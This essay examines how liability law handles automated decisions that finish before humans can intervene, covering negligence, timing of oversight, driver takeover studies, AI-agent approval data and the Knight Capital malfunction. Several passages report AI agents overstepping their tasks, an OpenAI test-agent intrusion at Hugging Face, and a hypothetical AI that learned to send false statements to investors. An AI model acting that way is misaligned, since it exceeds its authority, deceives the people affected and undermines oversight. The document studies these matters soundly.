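# Liability law and automated decisions that finish before a human can intervene

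## What liability law assumes about human oversight

Courts use liability law to decide who must answer for a harm. In private law, the injured person sues, usually for money, under either contract or tort, which covers wrongs that don't depend on a prior agreement. In criminal law, the state prosecutes and a court may punish. One event can lead to both kinds of case. In an example from CALI's textbook chapter *A 21st-Century Overview of Tort Law*, a driver who causes serious losses may be guilty of a crime and also owe damages for negligence. The plaintiff typically has to prove the case on the balance of probabilities, while the prosecutor typically has to prove it beyond reasonable doubt.

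Automated systems now trade securities, drive cars and write to customers, and some finish an act before anyone could notice it. The newest are AI agents, software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, the law reform body for England and Wales, points out that nobody can sue or prosecute these systems, because they are not legal persons. A court therefore has to find a company to hold accountable, or a person, who was often doing something else when the harm occurred.

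### What a claim has to show

Suppose a courier glances at her phone while driving a delivery van and hits a cyclist. To win damages, the cyclist has to show that there was an act, that it meets a standard of liability, that it caused his injury, and that a particular person is legally responsible. The act here is driving into him, though an omission, such as failing to brake, can also count.

Negligence, the usual standard for accidents, means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. A court therefore compares the courier with a reasonable driver on the same road, whatever she thought of her own driving. Most crimes and some civil claims also require a state of mind. In American tort law, a person intends a result if she acts in order to bring it about or knows that it is substantially certain to follow. A court opinion in Open Casebook's *Liability for Intentionally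 Inflicted Harm* applies this definition to a boy named Brian who had moved a chair. Nobody disputed that he had moved it, and the court went straight to the question of his intent. The courier would have intended the collision if she had steered at the cyclist. She would have been reckless, which is a step below intent, if she had been aware of a risk and unreasonably taken it.

Strict liability does not require fault. If the van's brakes had failed because of a manufacturing defect, the cyclist could recover from the manufacturer without proving that anyone at the factory had been careless.

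To prove causation, the cyclist must first show that he would not have been injured but for the courier's conduct. If he was already falling when she looked down, and the van would have struck him anyway, her glance did not cause his injury. He must also show that harm of this kind was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of her conduct. The courier may answer that a later, unconnected event broke the chain of causation. If lightning struck the cyclist in the hospital car park, that would probably count as such an intervening cause.

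That leaves the responsible person. The courier is legally responsible for her own driving, and her employer may be too, under vicarious liability, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

### The person whom the elements take for granted

Everything the court needs to know about the courier happened in one place within a few seconds. She was there and could have looked up, and a lawyer can ask her why she did not. The elements of a claim fit such cases so well that people can easily overlook how much they depend on someone like her being present.

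Rules about intent depend most on human oversight, because a court looks for what someone knew or wanted at the time of the act. The Law Commission imagines a company whose AI system handles all its communications with investors. The system has learned that false statements about the company's products bring in more agreements, and it writes and sends them without an employee reading them first. Under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, making such statements is a crime if the maker knows they are false or is reckless about whether they are. The company knew that its system was making statements but was unaware of any particular one. Proving recklessness would require showing that the company saw the risk of false statements and unreasonably took it. A company's guilt also generally depends on attribution, which treats a human's acts and state of mind as the company's own, and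 in this example no human knew that the statements were false.

Negligence requires a chance to prevent the harm, which is missing when an automated decision finishes before anyone can intervene. Asking whether a driver should have braked makes sense only if there was a driver and the driver had time to brake. Yadav (2016), in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets*, describes trading firms that meet neither condition. Their programs buy and sell in microseconds, too fast for people to decide each trade, so people write the instructions before the trading day begins, based on a best guess about how the market will behave.

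Causation, too, is easier to prove when there is a decision to examine. If nobody can explain a system's output, a plaintiff may struggle to show that the harm would not have happened but for a choice by its developer or deployer. The Law Commission adds that defendants might argue that the unexpected output was itself an intervening cause. A plaintiff also cannot treat the system as a careless employee. Whittaker (2026), in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, explains that vicarious liability in English law covers the wrongs of persons, so an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses an AI tool but not for the tool itself.

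Strict liability does not require a person at the scene, but it applies only where a rule imposes it. In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective goods. Whittaker notes that the Act currently covers AI built into physical products such as robots, but probably not pure software.

Liability law's assumptions about human oversight don't amount to a rule that somebody must have been watching. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the Scottish case of the snail in the ginger beer, the House of Lords long ago settled that a producer can be negligent towards a distant consumer. The claim lay against the producer, not the retailer, and depended on the care taken in making the drink. Nobody from the factory had to be in the room when the customer drank it. Somebody is ordinarily present, and the difficulty is working out which doctrines can apply without that.

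### Decision cycle, oversight cycle, intervention window

Three lengths of time determine whether a person could have stepped in. The decision cycle is the time an automated system takes to go from an input to an act that has effects in the world. The oversight cycle is the time people need to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and make the system stop. The intervention window runs from the first sign of a problem that a person could perceive to the point after which the harm cannot be prevented. If *O* is the length of the oversight cycle and *W* the length of the window, people can prevent the harm only when

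*O* ≤ *W*.

This condition does not depend on the length of the decision cycle. A program may act within a millisecond and still leave a wide window for intervention, if its act does damage slowly or can be reversed. The window may also be empty, when the harm is the first visible sign of trouble. The decision cycle does determine which kinds of supervision are possible. A person in the loop approves each act, so the decision cycle cannot be shorter than the time that person takes to think. A person on the loop watches and can stop the system, which is useful only while the condition above holds. When people are out of the loop, they have no part in the act before it takes effect.

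The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described the problem before it applied to many machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned about using a machine whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that its users lack the data they would need to intervene before it finishes. He argued that the operators of a fast machine may have full power to switch it off but learn too late that they should have done so, much as a patient with ataxia may have sound muscles but fall because he receives no signals about the position of his limbs. He also thought that people might understand how a machine had carried out a task only long after it had finished.

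Wiener's evidence was slight by present standards. It consisted of programs that learned to beat their own programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play, and fables such as the sorcerer's apprentice. He was writing about danger, not lawsuits, but his advice has a legal counterpart. He wrote that someone who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be quite sure beforehand that the purpose put into it is the one really desired. This shifts the time for taking care from when the machine acts to when people prepare it.

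### Too fast, too many, or unwatched

"No human could have intervened" can describe three different situations, and people who complain about automated decisions often run them together.

Sometimes a machine acts too fast for a person to stop it. Wiener's example is a car that has run head on into a wall by the time the driver can react. A watchful, well-trained person would have done no better, so blaming anyone for inattention during the act is pointless, and any fault must lie in what people did earlier.

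Sometimes there are too many acts to review, even though there would have been time to check any one of them. If a careful reader needs two minutes for each of the investor letters in the Law Commission's example, one employee could check forty letters a day in 80 minutes. Checking ten thousand a day would take about 42 people working eight hours each. Delaying each letter by an hour would not help if the company employs only one reader. The company could be criticized for deciding to send so many letters with so few people to check them, or for checking them without any sensible method of sampling.

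Sometimes a person could have stopped the act, but nobody was watching. Wiener also gives an example of this, in which a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output and its owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. No doctrine needs adjusting for this case, because a reasonable owner would have checked the warehouse during those six months.

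Whether an event finished before a human could intervene can depend on what counts as the act. In August 2012 a router at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, malfunctioned for about thirty minutes. Yadav cites market data showing 4.4 million more trades than on the previous trading day at the exchanges where Knight was active. Each order was too quick for a person to catch, but whether Knight's staff could have intervened during the malfunction depends on the length of their oversight cycle. A defendant therefore has an interest in treating each order as a separate act, while a plaintiff would rather treat the whole malfunction as one.

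### Speed is one problem and missing intent another

In some automated trading cases, the human purpose is plain. In April 2015 the US Department of Justice charged Navinder Sarao, a trader based in Britain, over his alleged part in the Flash Crash of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index dropped by nearly 1,000 points and rebounded. The charges included spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel so that other traders see demand or supply that does not exist. Economists dispute whether he could have caused the crash, but the purpose of his software is a separate question. Yadav treats his case and that of the firm Trillium Brokerage as easy ones, in which trading programs carried out a familiar form of deception. Sarao's software was slower than that of high-frequency firms, but its purpose would have been just as clear if it had been much faster.

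A slow machine can cause harm that nobody intended, just as a runaway trading program can. The Law Commission describes a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning, even though its makers had tested it rigorously and it was designed to recognise people and avoid hurting them. No one can tell whether the robot mistook the child for rubbish or calculated that the house would stay cleaner with the child incapacitated. The robot moves at the pace of housework, so a parent in the room might well have pulled it away.

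When an automated decision happens too fast for a human to intervene, the human loses the chance to prevent harm, so speed is relevant to negligence and to any duty to supervise. The machine's lack of intent matters only to claims that require a state of mind, and a slower machine would still not have one.

### Two views of what follows

On one view, automated decisions pose no great difficulty for the law, because it only has to look at earlier human choices. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, applies existing English rules to harm that nobody set out to cause. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which promotes English law for new technology, published the final statement in July 2026. Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting, said that in the real world there is always a user, "someone who has decided to deploy AI", and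 that this decision usually causes the harm, the Law Gazette reported. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the drafters would have courts deal with false statements by chatbots by examining careless decisions in design, testing and deployment rather than the output itself. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the drafters' view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable.

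Liability here depends largely on foreseeability, and the rule favours plaintiffs more than one might expect. The Law Commission explains, in discussing the robot, that even a very small risk can be reasonably foreseeable, and that nobody needs to have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) go further in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They argue that there are now so many public incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions that an agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk, and a deployer cannot use it as an excuse.

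The opposing view is that the standards lose their grip. Yadav's argument starts from the need to program in advance. Since the programs run on predictions, some error is inevitable however careful the firm, and because exchanges are linked, a small error can spread across them within seconds. A lenient negligence standard then leaves large losses with the people who suffer them, while a severe one still cannot prevent the errors. Strict liability would attach so often that a finding against a firm would reveal little about its conduct, and the losses could exceed anything the firm is able to pay. Punishing only deliberate wrongdoing lets the careless go. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, reports a related worry that has more to do with opacity than with speed: many tort scholars have concluded that it will ordinarily be infeasible to prove negligence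 or a product defect when nobody can see how an AI system reached its decision. Blycha and colleagues belong partly in this camp too, since they complain that courts answer such questions slowly and after the event, if at all. (They also propose a registration system of their own as the cure.)

The two sides partly address different questions. Lavy and his co-drafters ask whether an injured person has a claim in English private law, while Yadav asks whether liability deters and compensates in American securities markets. Both are right when a firm is liable for careless testing but lacks the money to cover the damage.

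They disagree about harm that occurs even though everyone took reasonable care beforehand. Lavy acknowledges this as one of the "liability gaps" that people raised when the taskforce consulted on its draft. The Law Commission answers that the law has never made someone pay for every harm, and that a gap calls for reform only if it defeats the purposes of liability. In the markets Yadav describes, though, such harm is not rare, because error is part of how the programs work. A firm that took only reasonable risks can still set off a loss far larger than the firm itself.

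## How much time people need and how much they get

Splitting the oversight cycle into its four stages turns the timing condition, *O* ≤ *W*, into

detection + understanding + decision + action ≤ *W*.

The action stage includes the time the machine takes to stop after someone tells it to, since a car has to brake and a trading program has to cancel its outstanding orders. If an employee could spot a mistaken payment at six in the evening and the bank can recall it until midnight, *W* is six hours.

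### What a delay costs

Many harms build up over time, as Knight Capital's did, and a late stop then still saves something. If losses accumulate at a steady rate *r*,

loss before the stop ≈ *r* × *O*.

Anything lost before the first visible sign comes on top.

Suppose a travel company's AI agent starts paying refunds to customers who are owed nothing, at a rate of $200 a second.

| What stops the agent | Delay | Loss |
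|---|---|---|
| A limit built into the payment software | 1 millisecond | $0.20 |
| An automatic alarm that suspends payments | 1 second | $200 |
| An employee who is watching, with a stop button | 10 seconds | $2,000 |
| An employee who answers an alert | 1 minute | $12,000 |
| An employee who investigates and phones a manager | 5 minutes | $60,000 |

The slowest response costs 300,000 times as much as the fastest. The 20-cent figure comes from a formula that treats refunds as a continuous flow, but they are paid one at a time. If each refund is $50, a limit that checks payments before they go out prevents any loss, while one that reacts afterwards allows a loss of at least $50. Suppose the last employee spends one minute noticing the problem, two understanding it, one getting permission and one stopping the agent. Letting her act without permission would save $12,000, as would an alarm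 that sounded a minute earlier.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the rate staying steady. If the rate started at $200 a second and doubled every minute, the five-minute loss would be about $537,000. If the refund account held only $20,000, the agent would empty it in 100 seconds at the steady rate, and an employee who needs five minutes would save none of it. The account balance would have worked as a crude pre-set limit, a bound that people fix in advance and that takes effect automatically.

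### Drivers who have to take back control

Researchers have measured the oversight cycle most thoroughly for drivers of conditionally automated cars, which drive themselves but ask the driver to take over when they reach a situation they can't handle. In a typical simulator experiment, the participant reads, watches a video or talks on the phone until the car issues a takeover request, and the experimenters time the response. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject and defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10% of its range.

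The broadest figures in their review come from a meta-analysis of 520 results by Zhang and colleagues. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Each result is the mean for one test condition, according to *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), so the spread among individual drivers must be wider. Times were shorter in real cars. Liang and colleagues calculate a mean of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, and they warn against applying simulator results directly to the road.

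Conditions account for part of the variation. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, younger drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than half a second, and age made no significant difference. Li and colleagues interrupted drivers who were reading, with no immediate danger ahead. The younger drivers took 3.61 seconds on average (standard deviation 1.79) and the older drivers took 4.33 seconds (standard deviation 1.84).

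For liability, the slow drivers matter most, because a window long enough for the average driver may have been too short for the one who crashed. Takeover times are typically skewed to the right, so a fair number of people need much longer than the mean. If the times of Li's older drivers followed a lognormal distribution, which has this shape, half of them would respond within about 4 seconds, but one in twenty would need more than 7.8 seconds and one in a hundred more than 10.3. At 108 km/h (30 metres a second), the slowest one in twenty would travel more than 234 metres before doing anything deliberate.

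A manufacturer can't solve this just by warning everyone much earlier. Drivers who have longer tend to take longer, so lengthening *W* also lengthens *O*, and the two sides of the timing condition are not independent. Drivers may also treat a very early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which takeovers improve as the time allowed rises above what the driver needs, then get worse when it becomes excessive.

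These experiments also leave out most of the detection stage, because an alarm tells the driver that something is wrong. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that many interventions in everyday driving have no takeover request from which to measure response time. Citing earlier research, it adds that takeover time alone does not show whether a takeover was safe, because safety also depends on how well the driver understood the situation.

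### Enough time and too little attention

Shortly before five one morning in February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. The law professor Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, which would have taken a second or two. The man died ten days later.

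Those riders had no duty to watch the escalator. People who do have to watch a machine tend to lose attention during a long, uneventful watch, and automation bias inclines them to accept what an automated system does even when there is evidence against it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, describes something similar among users of AI agents. One participant paid less attention to permission requests as they became familiar, and another often approved them without much thought while rushing to finish. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Anthropic makes the coding agent Claude Code and was explaining a product that asks for approval less often, so it had a reason to stress the problem.

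*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants supervised an agent that attempted 18 actions, seven of which overstepped its task. One group decided on every action as it came up and approved 96 of the 238 oversteps, or 40%. Another group wrote rules beforehand about what the agent could do, what it could not do and when it had to ask. The rules blocked 31 of that group's 245 oversteps and allowed 15, and the agent asked about the other 199. Participants approved 133 of those, or 67%.

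Some of that difference could come from sorting, since the rules had already removed cases that people would have refused. But sorting can't account for all of it, because 60% of all oversteps went ahead in the group with rules, against 40% in the group without them. People had approved nine in ten of the oversteps that went ahead under the rules. The agent waited for an answer each time, so its speed played no part. Approval rates don't show whether people approved because of automation bias, haste, or a sincere view that the action was acceptable. But given these rates, a record of human approval is by itself weak evidence that anyone exercised judgment.

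The same weakness appears in military targeting, where far more is at stake. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), citing Human Rights Watch and other reports, describes officers who approved the outputs of AI targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds, which is very little time to understand a case. They mainly confirmed a demographic characteristic and did not examine how the system had classified the person.

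### How often users stop AI agents

Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can switch this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users had all actions approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops. Anthropic interprets these findings as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

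That reading is plausible but generous. When Anthropic sorted a sample of interruptions by reason, the largest group, 32%, were cases where users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, users found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. The data don't show how many harmful actions went uninterrupted. They also come from one company's products, an AI model did the classifying, and they end in early 2026.

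The length of an agent's turn limits anyone's chance to intervene. The median turn was about 45 seconds, while the longest one in a thousand ran past 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes a few months earlier. An agent can take many actions in that time, and the user may be away. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that most supervision came after the agent had finished. Users interrupted only 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but pushed back with a correction after roughly 46% of prompts.

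Correcting an agent afterwards works well if its actions can be undone, and most apparently can. Of 998,481 actions sampled from Anthropic's programming interface, 0.8%, or about 8,000, looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Correction also requires knowing what happened, and only 20% of the developers studied in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) logged or audited their agents' actions. Even a well-equipped company can take days to find out. OpenAI took four days to trace a July 2026 intrusion at the AI firm Hugging Face to its own test agents.

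### Price swings that end in about a second

Some events in financial markets end before a person can intervene. Johnson and colleagues published the best-known count in 2013. In the 2012 preprint, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, they identified 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in stock prices between 2006 and 2011, or roughly a dozen per trading day, each lasting less than about 1.5 seconds. They argue that the market behaves differently below about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for spikes. Humans and machines trade together over longer periods, but they argue that extreme moves become frequent when only machines are fast enough to respond to one another.

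The fastest mean in the driving studies, 690 milliseconds, is longer than the 650-millisecond threshold, and those drivers were responding to an alarm with a simple physical task. A trader would have to notice the price, work out whether the fall was an error or news, and act. For an event this short, *O* exceeds *W* for everyone, however alert.

The cause of these events is less certain than their number. Johnson and colleagues attribute them to crowds of interacting algorithms. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) compares such events in the US stock market across several years and concludes that liquidity, the supply of standing offers to buy and sell, plays the dominant role. When there are few offers near the current price, a modest burst of orders can use them up and move the price a long way. The two explanations are compatible, since algorithms can both send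 the burst and withdraw the offers.

A plaintiff's case would depend on how the crash happened. If it emerged from many programs reacting to one another, each firm can argue that its program worked reasonably and that it could not have foreseen the combination. If one firm sent a large order into a thin market, the plaintiff can ask why the firm's software did not check how many offers were available. In either case, no person could have stopped the crash once it began, although an exchange may still prevent some of the loss by cancelling the trades afterwards.

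### Incidents in which nobody could stop the system

It would help to know how common such cases are among harms involving AI. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label how much autonomy the system had in each of 1,901 incidents. An act counted as "human-out-of-the-loop" if it took effect without anyone reviewing it or being able to stop it. The person harmed never counted as the human in the loop, and a company's automatic rule for every output did not count as review.

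They do not publish a share for that label because they were studying whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm that later occurred. A count from the data they released would still not measure speed, because the label covers both a car that swerved in half a second and a chatbot's false answer that no employee read, even if the answer stayed on a screen for a week.

Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Two language models from rival companies independently classified 1,400 incidents under rules he had fixed in advance, and he kept the 1,213 in which AI was central to the harm. No one stopped the system in 972 of them, or 80%. In 340 of those, somebody had a switch or legal power that could have stopped it but did not use it. In the other 632, just over half of the 1,213, stopping the system was possible in principle, but nobody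 had a way to do it.

When a system could not be stopped, reaction time usually had little to do with it. In 506 of the 632 incidents, the technical means to stop the system existed, but no one had the legal or institutional authority to use them. Perez's example is COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, which American courts kept using for years after its inaccuracy was documented. In the remaining 126 incidents, the technology was missing. These include the 2016 crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, when the cameras failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky.

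The pattern reverses for systems that act on their own in pursuit of a goal. Technology was the missing element in 30 of their 35 cases, half of which involved vehicles. Yet people stopped these systems in 32% of incidents overall, compared with 18% for tools that only produce an output.

All of these figures are uncertain. The two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of incidents, and their ratings of system autonomy were even less reliable. Perez classed harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps by convention, which inflates the figure of 506. The database also relies on news reports, which seldom cover harms that somebody quietly averted. For much the same reason, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which compares 695 incidents at low and high autonomy, draws no conclusions from differences in its counts.

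### Whether speed or delegation is to blame

Perez's figures lend some support to the objection that the trouble begins when an organization lets a machine act without a person's approval, and that how long the machine then takes matters little. COMPAS, for example, was a disaster that unfolded slowly. The objection also fits a common account of responsibility. Liu and Xu (2025) explain in *Human-controllable AI* that under the principle of "meaningful human control", which came out of debates about autonomous weapons, people can remain morally responsible for a system without controlling it from moment to moment. They must instead have a sound arrangement for understanding it, intervening and tracing responsibility. The objector can add that speed is just one of the things people choose when they delegate.

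In *Decision Time*, the philosopher Susser (2022) argues that speed has moral weight of its own, so speeding up a decision is never a neutral change, though it is not always a bad one. His clearest case is a social media message that reads like a death threat. Later posts might reveal that the recipient is a friend who had lured the sender to a surprise party. A moderation system that judges the message immediately cannot take those posts into account, however good its software is, because they have not been written yet. Susser also describes what he calls displacement, in which a faster decision moves burdens to another part of the process. For instance, if the system suspends the sender's account in a second, the sender may spend a week on the appeal.

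Susser's example is a good answer to the claim that only delegation matters, because a human moderator who had to decide within a second would make the same mistake. It also exposes a limit of the timing condition, which covers the time needed to stop an act that has gone wrong but not the time needed to find out whether it was wrong. A critic could reply that Susser's complaint is about accuracy rather than speed, and that it wouldn't apply to a fast system that revisited its decisions. That is partly true, but a system that revisits its decisions has in effect slowed down, and some decisions can't be revisited.

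To distinguish problems of speed from problems of delegation, one can imagine an attentive person beside the system, with full authority and a working switch. That person could have suspended COMPAS on any working day, so the fault there lay in how people had delegated the decision. In a 600-millisecond trading crash, the person would have seen the price fall and recover before they could stop the program. The refund agent falls between these cases, because the person might have saved $58,000 of the $60,000, but only by watching the payments as they happened.

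## Reasonable care when nobody could have acted in time

No trader could have stopped a crash that was over in 600 milliseconds, so no trader was careless in failing to stop it. To win, a plaintiff must point to an earlier decision that someone had time to consider. Engineers decided how the program would respond to a falling price, testers decided that it was ready, and a manager approved its release. Someone set limits on what it could do, or left it without any, and the firm decided who would watch it and what would appear on their screens. Any of these decisions may have fallen short of reasonable care.

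### Weighing a precaution against the loss it prevents

The best-known test for such decisions comes from a case about a missing watchman. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank. Her attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. Had he been aboard, he could have told nearby tugs that she was leaking, and their pumps could have kept her afloat. Judge Learned Hand decided whether the owner should have kept someone on board by comparing three quantities: what the precaution would cost (*B*, for burden), how likely the harm was without it (*P*) and how large the loss would then be (*L*). Under the resulting formula, which Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies to AI systems, leaving out a precaution is negligent when

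*B* < *P* × *L*.

The burden includes all the drawbacks of the precaution, such as delay and lost business. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so the right-hand side should include only the loss that the precaution would have prevented.

Suppose a trading program runs out of control once in 50 years on average, which makes *P* 0.02 a year. It then loses $2 million a minute for half an hour, for a total of $60 million. The firm could install an order cap, which checks each order before it goes out and halts the program once it has lost $100,000. The cap costs $150,000 a year, including the good trades it blocks by mistake. Or the firm could spend $400,000 a year on people who watch the program and can stop it within five minutes, after it has lost $10 million. The last column of the table shows what changes if the program loses the same $60 million in 20 seconds.

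| Precaution | Yearly cost | Expected yearly loss prevented, half-hour failure | Expected yearly loss prevented, 20-second failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order cap | $150,000 | $1,198,000 | $1,198,000 |
| Human monitor | $400,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

In the half-hour failure, either precaution is worth its cost, and a firm with neither is negligent. A firm that already employs monitors still needs the cap, which would save it another $198,000 a year, but a firm with a working cap doesn't need monitors, because they would save it at most another $2,000. In the 20-second failure, monitors achieve nothing, so a firm can't be negligent for failing to hire them, though it is still negligent for leaving out the cap.

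These figures are invented, and in a real case nobody would know *P* with any accuracy. That often matters less than one might expect. The cap in this example is worth buying as long as the program fails more than about once in 400 years, so the two sides' experts could disagree widely about the risk without affecting the result.

Htin thinks the formula breaks down for some AI systems. If a hospital buys a tool because it detects tumours that doctors cannot see, the burden on a doctor of verifying its findings "approaches infinity". That is true if the doctor checks by eye. But the hospital could also test the tool on past patients with known diagnoses, or order a biopsy in doubtful cases, and those precautions have ordinary costs. A court has to apply the formula separately to each precaution the plaintiff proposes.

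### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital's malfunction of 1 August 2012 illustrates such precautions. The facts come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its servers still held an unused feature called Power Peg. Power Peg had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete, but Knight had since moved the counter to another part of the program. The firm then installed new software that reused the signal for switching Power Peg on. A technician copied this software to seven servers but missed the eighth. On that server, the signal started Power Peg, which kept sending orders with no count to stop it.

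| Date | What happened | Time left before trading opened |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using Power Peg but leaves it in place | About nine years |
| 2005 | Knight moves the counter and doesn't retest Power Peg | About seven years |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician misses one of eight servers | Up to five days |
| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system starts sending emails about the error | 89 minutes |
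| 1 August, 9:30 a.m. | The market opens | None |

The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million executions, or completed trades, in about 45 minutes (somewhat longer than the half-hour in Yadav's account). That is roughly 19,000 trades per order and 1,500 per second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted share purchases and about $3.15 billion of unintended sales. It eventually lost more than $460 million. The SEC (2013) announced that the firm would pay a $12 million penalty.

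The SEC brought its case against Knight under a rule requiring brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to limit the risks of their access to the markets, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The standard is close to negligence, but the SEC did not have to prove that anyone had suffered a loss. A private plaintiff suing for negligence would have had more difficulty. Most of the loss fell on Knight. Other traders bought or sold at distorted prices, and in 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. But some of those traders gained, and American courts generally don't award negligence damages to strangers who have lost only money.

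### Which facts show fault

The largest figures are weak evidence of carelessness. A loss of $460 million shows that *L* was high, but a careful firm could have suffered it. Millions of trades from 212 orders show how badly the router failed, but not whether anyone should have expected it. Htin warns that courts tend to reason backwards from an accident to a missing precaution, and then to negligence. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, suggests that jurors may likewise treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable, and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

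Before the market opened, Knight's system sent a group of employees 97 emails that referred to the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees didn't generally read them when they arrived. If the system sent hundreds of harmless messages every morning, a reasonable employee might have ignored these as well. Whoever arranged for router errors to be reported to people who had no reason to look at them deserves more criticism than those employees. The SEC made much the same point when it said that a procedure for including the messages in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the event.

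The clearest evidence of Knight's fault is that it omitted cheap precautions. Nobody checked the technician's work, and no written procedure required a check. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. It can hardly have thought such measures impractical, since other groups at the firm had written procedures for installing software and one trading group had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. If the positions had grown at a steady rate, the account would have passed that limit in less than a second.

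Knight also had an earlier warning. After a test in October 2011, one of its desks mistakenly kept using the test data when real trading began, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether it could prevent erroneous orders from its other systems. A court applying the Hand formula would estimate *P* higher because of the earlier loss.

During the 45 minutes, senior staff saw the positions building up as the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where these came from because the account held positions from several sources. The monitoring screen they relied on didn't display the limits or send alerts, and its reports became inaccurate when trading was heavy. Technicians looked for the cause while the router went on trading. In one attempt at a repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Power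 Peg was also present on those servers, so further customer orders now set it off there.

The technicians were trying to understand the fault before stopping the machine. They could have disconnected the router first and looked for the cause afterwards, but Knight had no procedure for when to do so. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, but this figure only illustrates what the delay cost, because the $460 million total includes the cost of closing the positions and the losses did not build up evenly.

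### Haste as an excuse

Many American states recognise the sudden-emergency doctrine, under which courts deciding negligence claims compare a person who faced unexpected danger with a reasonable person in the same danger, not with one who had time to reflect. In *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation Co.* (1941), an armed robber climbed into a New York taxi and told the driver to go. The driver braked and jumped out while the cab was still moving, and it rolled onto the pavement and injured a mother and her two children. The court held that he had not been negligent, although leaving a moving car ordinarily would be.

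The emergency has to be unexpected, and the defendant can't rely on one he carelessly created. In *Caristo v. Sanzone* (2001), New York's highest court refused to treat ice on a hill as a sudden emergency for a driver who knew the weather was getting worse. In *Bedor v. Johnson* (2013), Colorado's supreme court told trial judges to stop giving juries a separate instruction on emergencies, because the ordinary standard of care already takes the circumstances into account.

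The technicians who removed the working software at Knight could fairly claim this leniency, but their employer could not, because it had caused the emergency by failing to update one server and had left them without a plan for handling it.

Choices programmed in advance are harder to excuse than split-second ones. If a child runs into the road, a driver who swerves into an oncoming car has had perhaps half a second to decide. A self-driving car might swerve just as quickly, but its engineers decided months earlier how it would respond. They had time to run simulations, compare alternatives and consult colleagues, so they can't claim the usual reason for leniency, that the person had no chance to think. They also can't easily call the event unexpected, because children running into the road is a known hazard.

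The emergency excuse may still apply in part, however. A driver in an emergency has no time to think or to find out more. Programming a car in advance gives engineers time to think, but not the information they would need about a particular emergency. If no sensor could distinguish a child from a drifting plastic bag in half a second, the engineers could not have told the car beforehand which one it would meet. Susser's moderation system had the same problem with posts that nobody had written yet. The plaintiff might reply that the car should have been going more slowly.

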